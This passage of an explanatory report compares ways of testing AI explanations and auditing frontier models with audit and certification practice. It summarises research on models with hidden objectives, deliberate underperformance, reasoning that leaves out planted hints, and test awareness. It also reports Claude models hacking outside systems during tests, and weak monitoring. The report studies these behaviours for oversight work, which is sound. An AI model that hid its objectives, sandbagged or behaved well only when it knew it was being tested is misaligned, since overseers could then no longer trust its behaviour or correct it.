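Predictions and attempted disproofs can expose a false explanation because they check the reviewer's beliefs against the model. Explaining back checks those beliefs against the developer's, and planted errors check them against whatever version of the explanation the tester thinks is correct. If the tool's account of the rejection is wrong, a reviewer who has learned it thoroughly could still do well at explaining back and finding planted errors.

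### Do language models' explanations help readers predict them?

Language models can write their own explanations, and researchers have mostly tested these by checking whether a reader can use them to predict the model's other answers. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) began with yes-or-no questions. If a model says eagles can fly because all birds can fly, a reader will expect it to say penguins can fly too. In one real case, GPT-4 said it was hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca because people in Muslim countries seldom eat pork, but when asked whether it was hard to find pork belly there, it answered no.

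The researchers had language models write follow-up questions for each explanation, and people judged what answer, if any, the explanation implied to each question. The model's real answer matched the implied one in 77% to 84% of cases, varying by model, with no clear difference between explanations written before the answer and those written after it. To check the method, the researchers made a model justify the answer it had not chosen. The match rate fell from 83% to 38%, so the method can distinguish a good explanation from a very bad one.

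People also rated how plausible the explanations were. Raters agreed moderately about what was plausible, but the correlation between plausibility and correct prediction was close to zero (0.01 or 0.02, depending on the measure). This directly supports Jacovi and Goldberg's warning that human approval measures only plausibility. At least on this task and with these older models, a compliance officer who approved the explanations that sounded best would do no better than one who chose at random at finding those that lead to correct predictions.

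Chen and colleagues did not ask people to predict the answers without an explanation, so a score of 80% does not show that the explanations helped. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) compared predictions made with and without explanations, again using yes-or-no questions and mostly older models. Explanations helped both people and language models acting as judges. Average accuracy rose by about 30 percentage points for a weaker judge and 15 for a stronger one, which already predicted fairly well and so had less room to improve. The judges could decline to guess, so part of the gain may have come from their being more willing to answer. The size of the gain also depended on how the researchers had altered the questions.

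Newer models did fairly well in a larger study by Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and members of the Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families, on 7,000 pairs of cases about subjects such as heart disease, income and employees who quit. The two cases in a pair came from real data and usually differed in only one or two details. Five other language models predicted the answer to the second case, with and without the explanation of the first. The researchers then calculated how much of the possible improvement the explanation had delivered:

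(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

Explanations from every model raised accuracy, by 4 to 11 percentage points, which was 11% to 37% of the possible improvement. By the same formula, the invented loan reviewer achieved (0.75 − 0.60) / 0.40, or 37.5%, about the same as the best models in the study. But with only 40 test cases, that result could be luck.

Between 5% and 15% of the explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five predictors got the second case wrong. In one example, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car drive on and kill four men and making it swerve and kill four women. It let the car drive on, explaining that it would not take active measures when the numbers were equal. Anyone relying on that principle would have predicted the same choice when the researchers swapped the men and women, but GPT-5.2 chose to swerve.

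The cases in this study were short descriptions with a fixed set of details, and the model chose between two answers. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) looked instead at mistakes and unusual behavior in response to open-ended prompts, which is closer to what an overseer investigates after something goes wrong. Two models, one small and one large, explained their own behavior, and five other models predicted what those two would do if the prompt changed. At first, the explanations did not improve the predictions. After training, the explanations helped weak predictors but made strong ones worse, because they contained confident, specific predictions that were often false.

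That result should worry anyone who hires skilled reviewers, because a novice may gain from an explanation that is right more often than the novice is, while an expert would have done better to ignore it. A bank therefore can't test an explanation on new employees and assume that its validators will benefit too. None of these three 2026 studies shows how much people gain, because two of them used only language models as predictors in the results described here, and the people in Hong and Roth's study answered general-knowledge questions.

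### What a model's stated reasoning leaves out

An explanation can improve predictions on average and still omit what mattered in a particular case, such as a hint planted in the prompt. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues measured how often models mentioned such a hint after changing their answer to follow it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it about 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 about 39%.

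Those models are old, and Mayne and colleagues argue that such tests become less informative as models improve, because they depend on tricking the model or catching it in an error. If a model no longer falls for hints, researchers have nothing to examine, even if it still misdescribes its ordinary decisions. Testing by prediction doesn't have this weakness. Overall, the text also helped with prediction when the researchers used the models' reasoning instead of the explanations written for users.

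The two kinds of result are compatible. A loan officer who always mentions income and debts will help listeners predict most decisions, even if the officer never mentions a prejudice that decides a few of them. An overseer can get useful evidence from a model's explanations about what usually drives its answers. To rule out a particular hidden influence, the overseer should change that influence and see whether the answer changes.

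### Auditing exercises with a planted flaw

Some researchers now plant the error in the model instead of the explanation. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to exploit the biases of reward models, the programs that score answers during training. For example, the model added chocolate to recipes where it didn't belong, having learned that reward models gave this higher scores. The researchers also trained the model not to admit this objective. Four teams that did not know the objective then had three days to investigate.

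The three teams that found it could examine the model's internals and training data, whereas the team that failed could only prompt the model and read its answers. Because only one team had such limited access, the exercise can't show how much of the difference was due to access. But it is a warning for a bank's validator who can only enter cases into a model bought from a vendor and look at the results.

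The teams knew there was something to find, which gave them a large advantage over an ordinary reviewer. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a later exercise that was more realistic because it included normal models. One team prepared five models, some of which deliberately underperformed under certain conditions, and another team tried to identify them. The second team could not reliably tell the underperforming models from the others. Tests that relied only on the models' answers failed when a model convincingly imitated a weaker one.

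*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) introduced a larger collection of 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behavior, such as flattering users or opposing AI regulation. An AI agent investigated the models with different sets of tools. Some tools that produced good evidence on their own did not help the agent reach the right conclusion. A bank that buys an excellent explanation tool could have the same problem if its reviewers don't know which results to look for or how to interpret them.

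Exercises with planted flaws test the whole process of oversight, including the tools, access and time, and everyone can check the answer. They don't show how many natural flaws a team would find, because researchers plant a flaw by a known method and usually make it definite enough to recognize. A flaw that arises by accident may be vague, depend on rare conditions, or have no single cause.

### AI assistants that explain a model to its overseer

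An overseer can also ask an AI assistant to explain the loan model. The assistant could read a long test log, find the 70% figure, rerun the model with hundreds of altered applications, and answer "what if" questions at any hour. This could be better than relying on a 20-page validation report and a busy validator.

An assistant is also another intermediary, and if it can't run the model, it can only guess at whatever the documents leave out. Mayne and colleagues found that a model's own explanations of its answers helped predictors more than explanations from other models did, even stronger ones. This is some evidence that even a very capable assistant guesses less well than the model being explained.

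An assistant may also strengthen the illusion of understanding. Sloman and Rabb's participants felt they understood a phenomenon better only if scientists were free to share what they knew, and an assistant makes expert explanations available all the time. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* predicts that such illusions will grow as information becomes easier to get. Martens and colleagues point out that an explanation can also lead users to follow a bad recommendation if it fits what they already believe. A conversational assistant that adapts to its user might produce many such explanations.

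The tests used for other explanations also work for explanations that intermediaries pass on. The bank can have a reviewer predict the loan model's decisions with no explanation, with the validator's report, and with the assistant's version of that report, using a different random set of cases each time. The reviewer should also say how confident they are in each prediction. If the assistant's version raises confidence but not accuracy, it is making the reviewer worse at knowing when to ask for help.

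Overseers can test the assistant itself by planting an error in the material it explains. A colleague could give it a validation report in which two attributions contradict the test results, and see whether it points out the conflict, repeats the error, or writes a fluent paragraph that hides the conflict. To test whether a caveat reaches the reviewer, the colleague could put the 70% figure in an appendix, have the assistant explain the report, and then ask the reviewer which applicants need a second check.

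An assistant can search for flaws as well as explain them. In *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (2025), Bricken, Wang and colleagues had an AI agent investigate the model that Marks and colleagues had trained to have a hidden objective. A single run identified the objective 13% of the time, and combining the findings of many runs raised this to 42%. An overseer who received a confident report from a single run would have needed to know that most such runs failed. Agents have become much more capable since then, so these figures probably understate what agents could do now.

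Whether the reviewer may use the assistant during a test depends on what the bank wants to learn. If the two will always work together, it makes sense to test them together. If the reviewer will sign a statement that they personally understand why the evidence supports an explanation, they should take at least part of the test alone, because the assistant could otherwise supply every answer.

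## What do those who vouch for AI systems certify today?

A bank can give its own reviewers tests like these. It is harder to test everyone who vouches for a frontier model, one of the most capable AI models of its time. The developer's research teams study the model, and the company uses their evidence to write a risk report, in which it makes its case about how likely the model is to cause serious harm. An outside assessor may review the report, and boards and officials may rely on that review. The public gets the parts the company is willing to release, often through the news.

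The table describes this chain mainly as it works at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

| Who | What they see | What they may not see | What they vouch for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research teams | The model, its training and records of its behavior | Much of the record, which is too long for anyone to read | Their test results |
| Authors of the risk report | The teams' evidence | Problems the teams missed | That the risk is low |
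| Outside assessor | Anything from the report alone to what an employee can see | Whatever the agreement leaves out | Their own judgment of the company's claim |
| Board or government | What the company and the assessor pass on | Evidence that neither passes on | From January 2027, a board committee is to review whether the company kept its pledges |
| Public | Redacted reports and news coverage | The redacted evidence | Nothing |

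### What the research teams see

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into other organizations' computer systems while researchers were testing the models' hacking skills. According to the test instructions, Claude was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the internet.

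Anthropic found three of the incidents by having an AI agent search about 141,000 transcripts. That search missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Staff noticed these transcripts, which included the fourth incident, in August while assembling material for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. Having to gather evidence for an outsider therefore helped uncover an incident before METR had examined anything.

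Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

Finding all four incidents again is encouraging, but a search with an independent 80% chance of catching each one would still find all four 41% of the time. All four also came from tests built by the same partner with the same mistake, so they can't show how well the search finds other kinds of incident.

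### Interpretability findings in system cards

Companies publish system cards, which describe a new model's abilities and the safety tests it went through. Some cards now include interpretability findings, often from checks for evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. A model that behaves well only when it recognizes a test would look safer than it is.

Anthropic's September 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 contains an early example. When researchers suppressed internal features associated with fake or suspicious situations, the model misbehaved more often in some tests, though generally no more than earlier Claude models had. Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, Anthropic's researchers also used natural language autoencoders, which describe a model's internal states in English, and found cases in which the model seemed to believe it was being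 tested but didn't say so.

The first finding is stronger evidence of a cause because the researchers changed something inside the model and saw its behavior change, as they did when they swapped Texas for California. It supports the claim that the model's recognition of tests had some effect on its behavior in those tests. But it doesn't show that the researchers found every relevant feature, and suppressing a feature may disturb other things the model is doing.

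A description from an autoencoder is weaker evidence on its own, and even the method's developers advise confirming it by other means. Under this advice, a system card would include the confirming test next to the description so that an assessor could judge both.

### The company's risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also lists among its limitations that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes. The report came out in August and is 186 pages long, according to the ai.rud.is blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Its section on misalignment, meaning behavior that conflicts with what a model's developers intend, deals mainly with Claude Mythos 5 and a model identified only as "Model 2".

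The section argues for eight claims:

1. Models are unlikely to have strong abilities that they hide.
2. The expected harm from misalignment the company knows about is low.
3. Severe misalignment that affects a model's behavior everywhere, and that the company doesn't know about, is very unlikely.
4. The expected harm from severe misalignment that appears only in certain contexts, and that the company doesn't know about, is low.
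5. If known or context-dependent misalignment did threaten a catastrophe, the company's precautions would be likely to prevent it.
6. They would be only somewhat likely to prevent one if the misalignment was unknown and affected behavior everywhere.
7. The analysis of possible threats is sufficient.
8. The risk that somebody deliberately makes a model misaligned is low.

Anthropic gives four reasons for the third claim: its experience with earlier models, its experience with training designed to produce misalignment, how it trained these models, and its tests of their alignment. It says two of these reasons make such misalignment "unlikely" and the other two make it "somewhat unlikely", but it concludes that such misalignment is "very unlikely".

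Several modest reasons can add up to a strong one if they fail independently. Suppose, in an invented example, that a model has a 20% initial chance of such misalignment. Each of four reasons always looks reassuring if the model is sound, and looks reassuring half the time if it isn't. When all four look reassuring, the chance of misalignment falls to 1.5% if the reasons fail independently, but only to 11% if they all fail together. A model that recognized when it was being tested could make several of these reasons fail at once.

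The report also contains Claude's review of the risk assessment. Claude may well find mistakes in a long argument, but its approval is not independent evidence when the argument is about Claude models.

METR and other assessors may see a fuller version of the report than the public does. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), a consultant's commentary, compares what the two versions said about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. In the public version, Anthropic said research had become significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the fuller version, it gave a central estimate of just under 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

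METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private report's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public wording was consistent with the central estimate but left out how close that estimate was to two and how unsure the company was, which is uncertainty absorption at the point where the explanation leaves the company.

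### METR's review of the misalignment section

The best recent example of a limited endorsement is METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. Anthropic had called this risk "very low" in its previous report, as ai.rud.is points out.

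METR's access was narrow. The reviewers relied solely on the internal version of the risk report and called their own review "relatively lightweight". They could judge whether Anthropic's argument was coherent and its evidence strong enough, but they did not test the models. Anthropic could also veto the review or redact any part of it. According to Jurkovic and colleagues, Anthropic made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions after receiving the company's comments. METR did make minor changes to wording and clarity, and an improvement in method.

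METR's best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. It put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. A more capable model therefore needs a new assessment, even if nothing else has changed. If the endorsement had rested mainly on safeguards that would stop a misaligned model, it might have lasted longer, because the same safeguards may also protect against the next model.

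The reviewers were much more critical of the evidence. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. If a method is likely to return "low" even when the risk is high, a "low" result is weak evidence that the risk is low.

METR also saw examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version. These led its reviewers to think that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The reviewers couldn't show readers the examples, but they could say which way the examples had changed their view.

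METR therefore vouched for Anthropic's conclusion without vouching for its argument. It had done the same in May 2026, when it reviewed a section of the company's February report about the risk that AI would automate research and development. METR (2026) agreed that the risk was very low but would probably have disagreed based on the report alone. Later evidence persuaded it, including its own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated research in any important field. The report's staff survey provided little evidence, partly because the sample was small, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no".

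On a form with only "approve" and "reject", either answer would have misled readers about METR's view.

### Did news reports keep the limits?

In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz shortened METR's view to the heading "METR Questions Risk Report Methodology But Affirms Risk is Low". Those ten words include both METR's agreement and its main doubt, which suggests that lack of space isn't always the reason a caveat disappears. But "affirms" is too strong for METR's best guess, and the heading leaves out that METR's agreement depended on the models' limited capabilities.

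Headlines about the assessors' independence left out more. On October 15, Anthropic announced that six METR staff would get access similar to an employee's. The company could not veto their reports but could require narrow redactions. According to the French headline of *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026), Anthropic would not be able to silence them. The Japanese headline of *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) also included the lack of a veto. Neither headline mentioned that Anthropic could require redactions.

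Three weeks later, METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative for them. The company could therefore prevent readers from checking METR's reasoning. Brinsa wrote in the title and subtitle of his commentary that the public had received the verdict without the evidence.

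These are only a few headlines, and an article may include a caveat that its headline omits. Still, many people read only the headline.

### The terms that assessors work under

Until recently, a company could have considerable control over what an assessor published about it. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post. When METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic could edit the summary before METR signed off on the final text. That assessment relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. METR also had ten business days to run a few tests of its own.

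Anthropic and OpenAI now offer better terms to embedded assessors, who work inside the company. The table compares Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) with OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which followed in mid-November.

| Subject | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Assessors | METR, with other evaluators on weaker terms | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
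| Access | Similar to an employee's for six METR staff, less for others | Within a scope agreed with each assessor |
| Publication | No veto over METR's reports; others have more limited rights to publish | Assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can request a delay |
| Redaction | Can require narrow redactions | Can redact confidential information |

METR seems to have better access at Anthropic than the assessors in OpenAI's scheme have at OpenAI. According to 春夏冬, METR's staff can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk team, on company hardware and in company offices. An assessor with an agreed scope may do excellent work within it but can't vouch for anything outside it. However, OpenAI's scheme involves four organizations, and one may notice a fault that another overlooks.

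The terms on redaction are harder to compare, because much depends on how each company uses its right to redact. Anthropic described the redactions in November's assessment as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This may be a good reason, since a report that helped competitors speed up their research could worsen the risk it describes. But the same information is commercially valuable, so the public can't easily tell whether a company redacted it for safety or for commercial advantage.

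METR did have the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted information and whether METR's findings depended on it. METR used this right to publish a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Its earlier *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, stated that, except where noted, no company had redacted anything else important to the report's conclusions. Readers who compare the two statements can tell that they should rely more on METR's word in the later case.

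An assessor also needs to be independent. Anthropic says that its evaluators should not hold equity in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. They need the expertise to understand how a test can go wrong, for instance because a model pretends to share its developers' aims.

Accenture, a consulting firm, became Anthropic's first embedded evaluator in September, but whether it is independent enough is debatable. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic funds the work directly and that Accenture is the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years. The money may be a small part of Accenture's income, but it could matter a lot to Faculty, the Accenture business that leads the evaluations.

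Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) argues that Accenture's knowledge of how businesses use AI will inform its evaluations. Both companies have an interest in this being true. Anthropic also admits that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators may see or how they should report, and no settled way to fund them. It would prefer pooled or government funding, but neither exists yet.

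### The auditors in the White House accord

On September 29, 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord on AI safety with President Trump. It has four layers: safety controls, internal monitoring, independent audits and oversight by company boards. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the accord is voluntary. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) adds that the signers called it "morally binding" and that federal legislation could follow. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summarizes part of the message to companies as "police yourselves".

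The accord originally had no deadlines. In early December, the companies and the administration agreed on some, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, lists as follows:

| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
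| December 31, 2026 | Announce a plan and timeline for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance |

These commitments give little detail on what the auditors are to check. According to the headline of Stan's article, they will "monitor model safety", but this is also the internal team's job. An auditor who both monitored a model and audited the people monitoring it would partly be checking their own work.

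The list doesn't name an auditing standard either. The closest thing is the minimum standards for safety controls, but these are internal to each company and aren't due until a month after the auditor is. An auditor who started on December 31 might have no written standards to check against. Once the standards exist, the auditor could confirm that a company meets them, but a company with lax standards could pass more easily than one with strict ones.

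The list also sets no qualifications for auditors. Anthropic describes the pledge as a commitment to work with "independent external auditors or evaluators", which could include a research nonprofit like METR or a consulting firm like Accenture. A company that already has such a partner may therefore need to do little by the deadline. Accounting and consulting firms that welcome the accord may themselves stand to benefit, since it could bring them new clients.

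A good standard would be hard to write quickly. CDT's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), an overview from a US civil liberties group, notes that tests that reliably measure what assessors want to know are very difficult to build. People also disagree about which risks matter most and how they might arise. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports similar doubts about the state of the science and the independence of the field. Bank supervisors' guidance on models excludes generative AI, so it does not provide a ready-made alternative.

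The deadline also applies only to hiring an auditor. Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. On January 1, a company could truthfully announce that it had met the commitment even if no one had audited anything yet. A reader could easily take "We have hired an auditor" to mean that somebody has checked the company's models.

### Importers and distributors under the EU AI Act

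The European Union's AI Act is much more specific about what some intermediaries must check, but asks them to check much less. It applies to systems that the law classifies as high-risk, such as those that assess whether people are creditworthy. If a German bank bought the invented loan model from an American vendor through a European importer, the importer would have to verify that:

- the vendor had carried out the required conformity assessment, a check of whether the system meets the Act's requirements;
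- the vendor had drawn up the technical documentation;
- the system had the CE marking, by which a vendor declares that a product meets EU rules, and came with a declaration of conformity and instructions for use;
- the vendor had appointed a representative in the EU.

The importer must also put its own name and contact address on the system, its packaging or its documents. A distributor further down the chain checks that the system has the CE marking, the declaration and the instructions, and that the vendor and importer have met certain duties, such as identifying themselves.

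Neither has to run the model or understand how it reaches a decision. Of the four claims a signature can confirm, they mostly verify that documents exist and that somebody carried out the stated checks. For credit scoring, the vendor may carry out the conformity assessment without an outside body. The importer would then verify that the vendor had checked its own product.

As a safeguard, an importer with sufficient reason to believe that a system doesn't comply, or that its documents are false, must not put it on the market until the problem is fixed. For example, an importer who saw the 70% figure might have to ask whether the vendor's documentation disclosed it. Distributors have a similar duty based on the information they have. Both duties resemble the US rule for directors who rely on a named expert.

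The duties were due to apply from August 2026, but amendments that year postponed them. They now apply from December 2, 2027 to systems such as those used for credit scoring, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as medical devices. Developers of general-purpose models, including frontier models, have separate obligations under the Act.

The importer's claim is modest enough that someone without technical training can make it honestly. But a loan applicant who learned that the model had a CE marking and had passed an importer's checks might conclude that an independent expert had tested it. Bank staff in Hong Kong made a similar mistake when they read "authorized by SFC" as approval of the Minibonds themselves.

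## How can a certificate claim only what its signer knows?

Readers can misunderstand auditors as easily as they can misunderstand importers. Investors, for example, may take a signed audit report as a guarantee that the company is sound. The profession has developed standard wording for stating how much an auditor checked and what the auditor could not confirm.

### Reasonable and limited assurance

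Assurance is a formal statement by an independent party of how much confidence its checks justify in a claim. The IAASB's *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), from the board that sets international auditing standards, covers assurance about almost anything except past financial accounts. An assessor could in principle use it for a bank's explanation tool. It provides for two levels of assurance:

| | Reasonable assurance | Limited assurance |
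|---|---|---|
| What the assessor concludes | The information meets the stated criteria in all material respects | The assessor's checks turned up nothing to suggest that it doesn't |
| Evidence needed | An assessment of the risks of serious error, an evaluation of the controls that should prevent it, and tests of any controls the assessor relies on | Checks of the areas where serious errors are likely, and further checks if something looks wrong |
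| What the report must tell readers | What work the assessor did | What work the assessor did, and that the assurance is "substantially lower" |

Reasonable assurance is the higher level, but it falls short of certainty because the assessor only has to reduce the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level. Limited assurance leaves a greater risk, but the work must still raise readers' confidence by more than a trivial amount. The standard doesn't set a percentage for either level.

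A conclusion that no problems were found means little to a reader who doesn't know how thoroughly the assessor checked. Suppose a validator picks some of the loan tool's explanations at random, tests each one on the loan model, and finds no errors. After 30 explanations, the validator can be 95% confident only that fewer than about one in ten are wrong. After 300, the limit falls to about one in a hundred. The summary of the work is therefore an important part of a limited assurance report.

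Both levels also need criteria for judging the claim. Nobody can give assurance that explanations are "accurate" until the bank decides what counts as accurate. The bank might require that replacing the top-listed input with a typical value changes the loan model's score more than replacing any other input does.

An accountant who can't support either level of assurance can still report what they did. In an agreed-upon procedures engagement, the client and the accountant agree on a list of checks, and the accountant reports the results without drawing a conclusion. The IAASB does not count this as assurance. The report confirms only that somebody carried out the stated checks, which is often all that a signer knows.

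One report can also combine levels of assurance. The IAASB has published sample sustainability reports that do this, according to Finance Director Europe's *IAASB publishes new ISSA 5000 reports*. A bank could ask for reasonable assurance about explanations for applicants with long account histories and limited assurance about the rest.

### Qualified opinions, adverse opinions and disclaimers

An auditor who finds a problem has to decide how far it spreads. Under the IAASB's *ISA 705 (Revised), Modifications to the Opinion in the Independent Auditor's Report*, a problem is pervasive if it is not confined to specific parts of the accounts, if it affects a substantial proportion of them, or if it concerns disclosures that readers need in order to understand them. The form of the opinion depends on this and on whether the auditor found an error or lacked evidence:

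| | Material but not pervasive | Material and pervasive |
|---|---|---|
| The evidence shows an error | Qualified opinion: the accounts are sound except for this error | Adverse opinion: the accounts are not sound |
| The auditor could not get enough evidence | Qualified opinion: the accounts are sound except for the possible effects of what the auditor could not check | Disclaimer of opinion: the auditor has no opinion |

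In an audit report, a disclaimer of opinion means that the auditor tried and failed to get enough evidence to form an opinion. An adverse opinion is harsher and needs more evidence, because the auditor must show that the accounts are wrong.

If a validator reran the loan tool's model and found that the listed reasons were often wrong for short account histories but otherwise sound, the validator would give a qualified opinion. If the reasons were wrong for most applicants, the opinion would be adverse. If the vendor refused to let the validator run the model, the validator could honestly give only a disclaimer, however good the vendor's own report looked.

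Auditors can also add a paragraph that draws attention to something important without changing their conclusion. ISAE 3000 requires assessors to keep such paragraphs clearly separate from the conclusion. The 70% figure limits what the validator can conclude, so a bank that put it in such a paragraph, under "other observations", would be hiding a qualification.

### Does naming the signer improve the work?

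Precise wording is of little use if the signer chooses it carelessly. Regulators have hoped that people would work harder if they had to sign the result in their own name, and several countries have tested this on audit partners, the accountants who lead audits.

Carcello and Li (2013), in *Costs and Benefits of Requiring an Engagement Partner Signature*, studied the United Kingdom before and after it required partners to sign audit reports personally. They compared British companies with similar ones in the United States and the rest of Europe. Audits generally appeared to improve after the change, and fees rose significantly. However, the British rule came into force around the time of the 2008 financial crisis and other changes in company law, either of which could have affected the comparison.

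Later studies found much less. From 2017, US audit firms had to name the partner on a separate form, which could appear up to 35 days after the report. Cunningham, Li and colleagues found in *What's in a Name?* (2019) that several measures of quality improved from one year to the next. But when they compared the companies with others that the rule did not newly affect, eight of nine measures showed no significant effect. The separate form may have weakened the effect, because US partners still signed only the firm's name on the report.

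Canada offered a better test because different groups of companies came under different naming rules at different times. *Engagement partner identification format and audit quality* (Bédard, Brousseau and Sirois, 2024) examined three ways of identifying the partner, including a name in the report itself, using eight measures of audit quality. Only three of the 32 main results were significant, all of them positive, but chance alone would produce one or two at the usual 5% threshold.

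Naming people may also have side effects. In a theoretical model by Deng, Kim and Ye (*Audit Partner Identification, Assignment, and the Labor Market for Audit Talent*), firms assign partners to less suitable clients to stop them from building a reputation that other employers would notice. A bank still has good reason to put names on its certificates, since readers then know whom to ask, but the names alone probably won't make the checks much better.

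### Executives who certify their accounts

The US Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires chief executives and chief financial officers to certify their companies' reports. They state that a report contains no material misstatement or omission, that they have evaluated the company's controls, and that they have told the board's audit committee about any serious weaknesses.

It is unclear whether investors learned much from the first certificates. In June 2002 the SEC ordered executives at 688 large companies to certify their earnings by August 14. *Is CEO Certification of Earnings Numbers Value-Relevant?* (Bhattacharya, Groznik and Haslem, 2007) found no reaction in share prices, even for companies that failed to certify. Another study did find a reaction, and Coates and Srinivasan (2014), in *SOX after Ten Years*, could not reconcile the two results because the studies used different methods.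 Share prices are also an indirect measure, since executives might take more care over a report without investors noticing.

Coates and Srinivasan reviewed more than 120 studies of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Financial reporting seems to have improved after the act, but it applied to nearly all large US companies at once, so researchers had no good comparison group. Section 404, which requires companies to report on their internal controls and most of them to have an auditor check those controls, is easier to study because companies whose shares were worth less than $75 million did not have to comply at first. One study found that companies just above that line reported their earnings more cautiously in 2004 than those just below it. The evidence is therefore stronger for making companies test and disclose something than for making an executive sign.

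Two other findings are harder to interpret. *Do CEO/CFO Certifications Provide a Signal of Credible Financial Reporting?* (2014) found that companies whose executives certified voluntarily were less likely to inflate their earnings, but this may be because honest executives are more willing to sign. Pozner, Mohliver and Moore found that after the act, companies subject to Section 404 became less likely to replace their chief executive when they had to correct their accounts, while exempt companies became more likely to do so. Perhaps compliance reassured investors who would otherwise have wanted a new chief executive. If so, certification can protect executives even after the certified figures turn out to be wrong.

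Kraft Heinz had to restate several years of accounts because of misconduct from late 2015 to the end of 2018, when the law required certificates with every quarterly and annual report. The company paid $62 million to settle the case. The SEC also charged two people, the company's former chief operating officer and former chief procurement officer, but the law doesn't require people in either post to certify reports. The legal scholar Marc Steinberg finds that the SEC has seldom enforced the certification rule, so nobody knows how executives would behave if they expected enforcement.

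### Chains of sub-certification

A chief executive can't check every figure, so companies ask other staff to sign statements vouching for the information they supply. EY's *Corporate governance in focus*, which reports a 2025 survey of 102 companies, calls these statements sub-certifications. The law does not require them, but 92% of the companies use them every quarter, and 84% have more than 11 employees sign, according to *Sub-Certifications Are a Common Practice with Significant Variation* (2026). More than half have automated the process.

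Sub-certification can let people who know the evidence better sign for it. A division's controller knows far more about that division's sales than the chief executive does. But an earlier survey, the Society for Corporate Governance's *Benchmarking SOX 302 Sub-Certifications* (2018), found that more than 48% of respondents used only one version of the form. With a single form, a lawyer and an accountant may have to confirm the same sentence, although they know different things.

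FindLaw's *Please Sign Here*, a legal guide for executives, warns that with sub-certification nobody may know who is ultimately responsible. The chief executive relies on the junior managers' signatures, but a junior manager may assume that someone senior will check. An employee who discovers that a superior has signed a false statement may also feel that it is now the superior's responsibility.

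If the developer, the validator and the compliance officer all sign "the explanations are accurate", the bank may still have no evidence that they are. It would learn more if the developer certified the test data, the validator certified the comparison with the loan model, and the compliance officer certified the wording of the letters.

### Experiments on promises of honesty

A 2012 paper reported that people cheated less if they signed a declaration at the top of a form, before filling it in, than if they signed at the bottom. Some governments adopted the idea. *Signing at the beginning versus at the end does not decrease dishonesty* (Kristal, Whillans and colleagues, 2020) found no benefit in six studies with 5,794 participants, run by the original researchers and two colleagues. Data Colada, a blog about research methods, later published evidence of fraud in the 2012 paper's data on car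 insurance customers, and the journal retracted that paper in September 2021.

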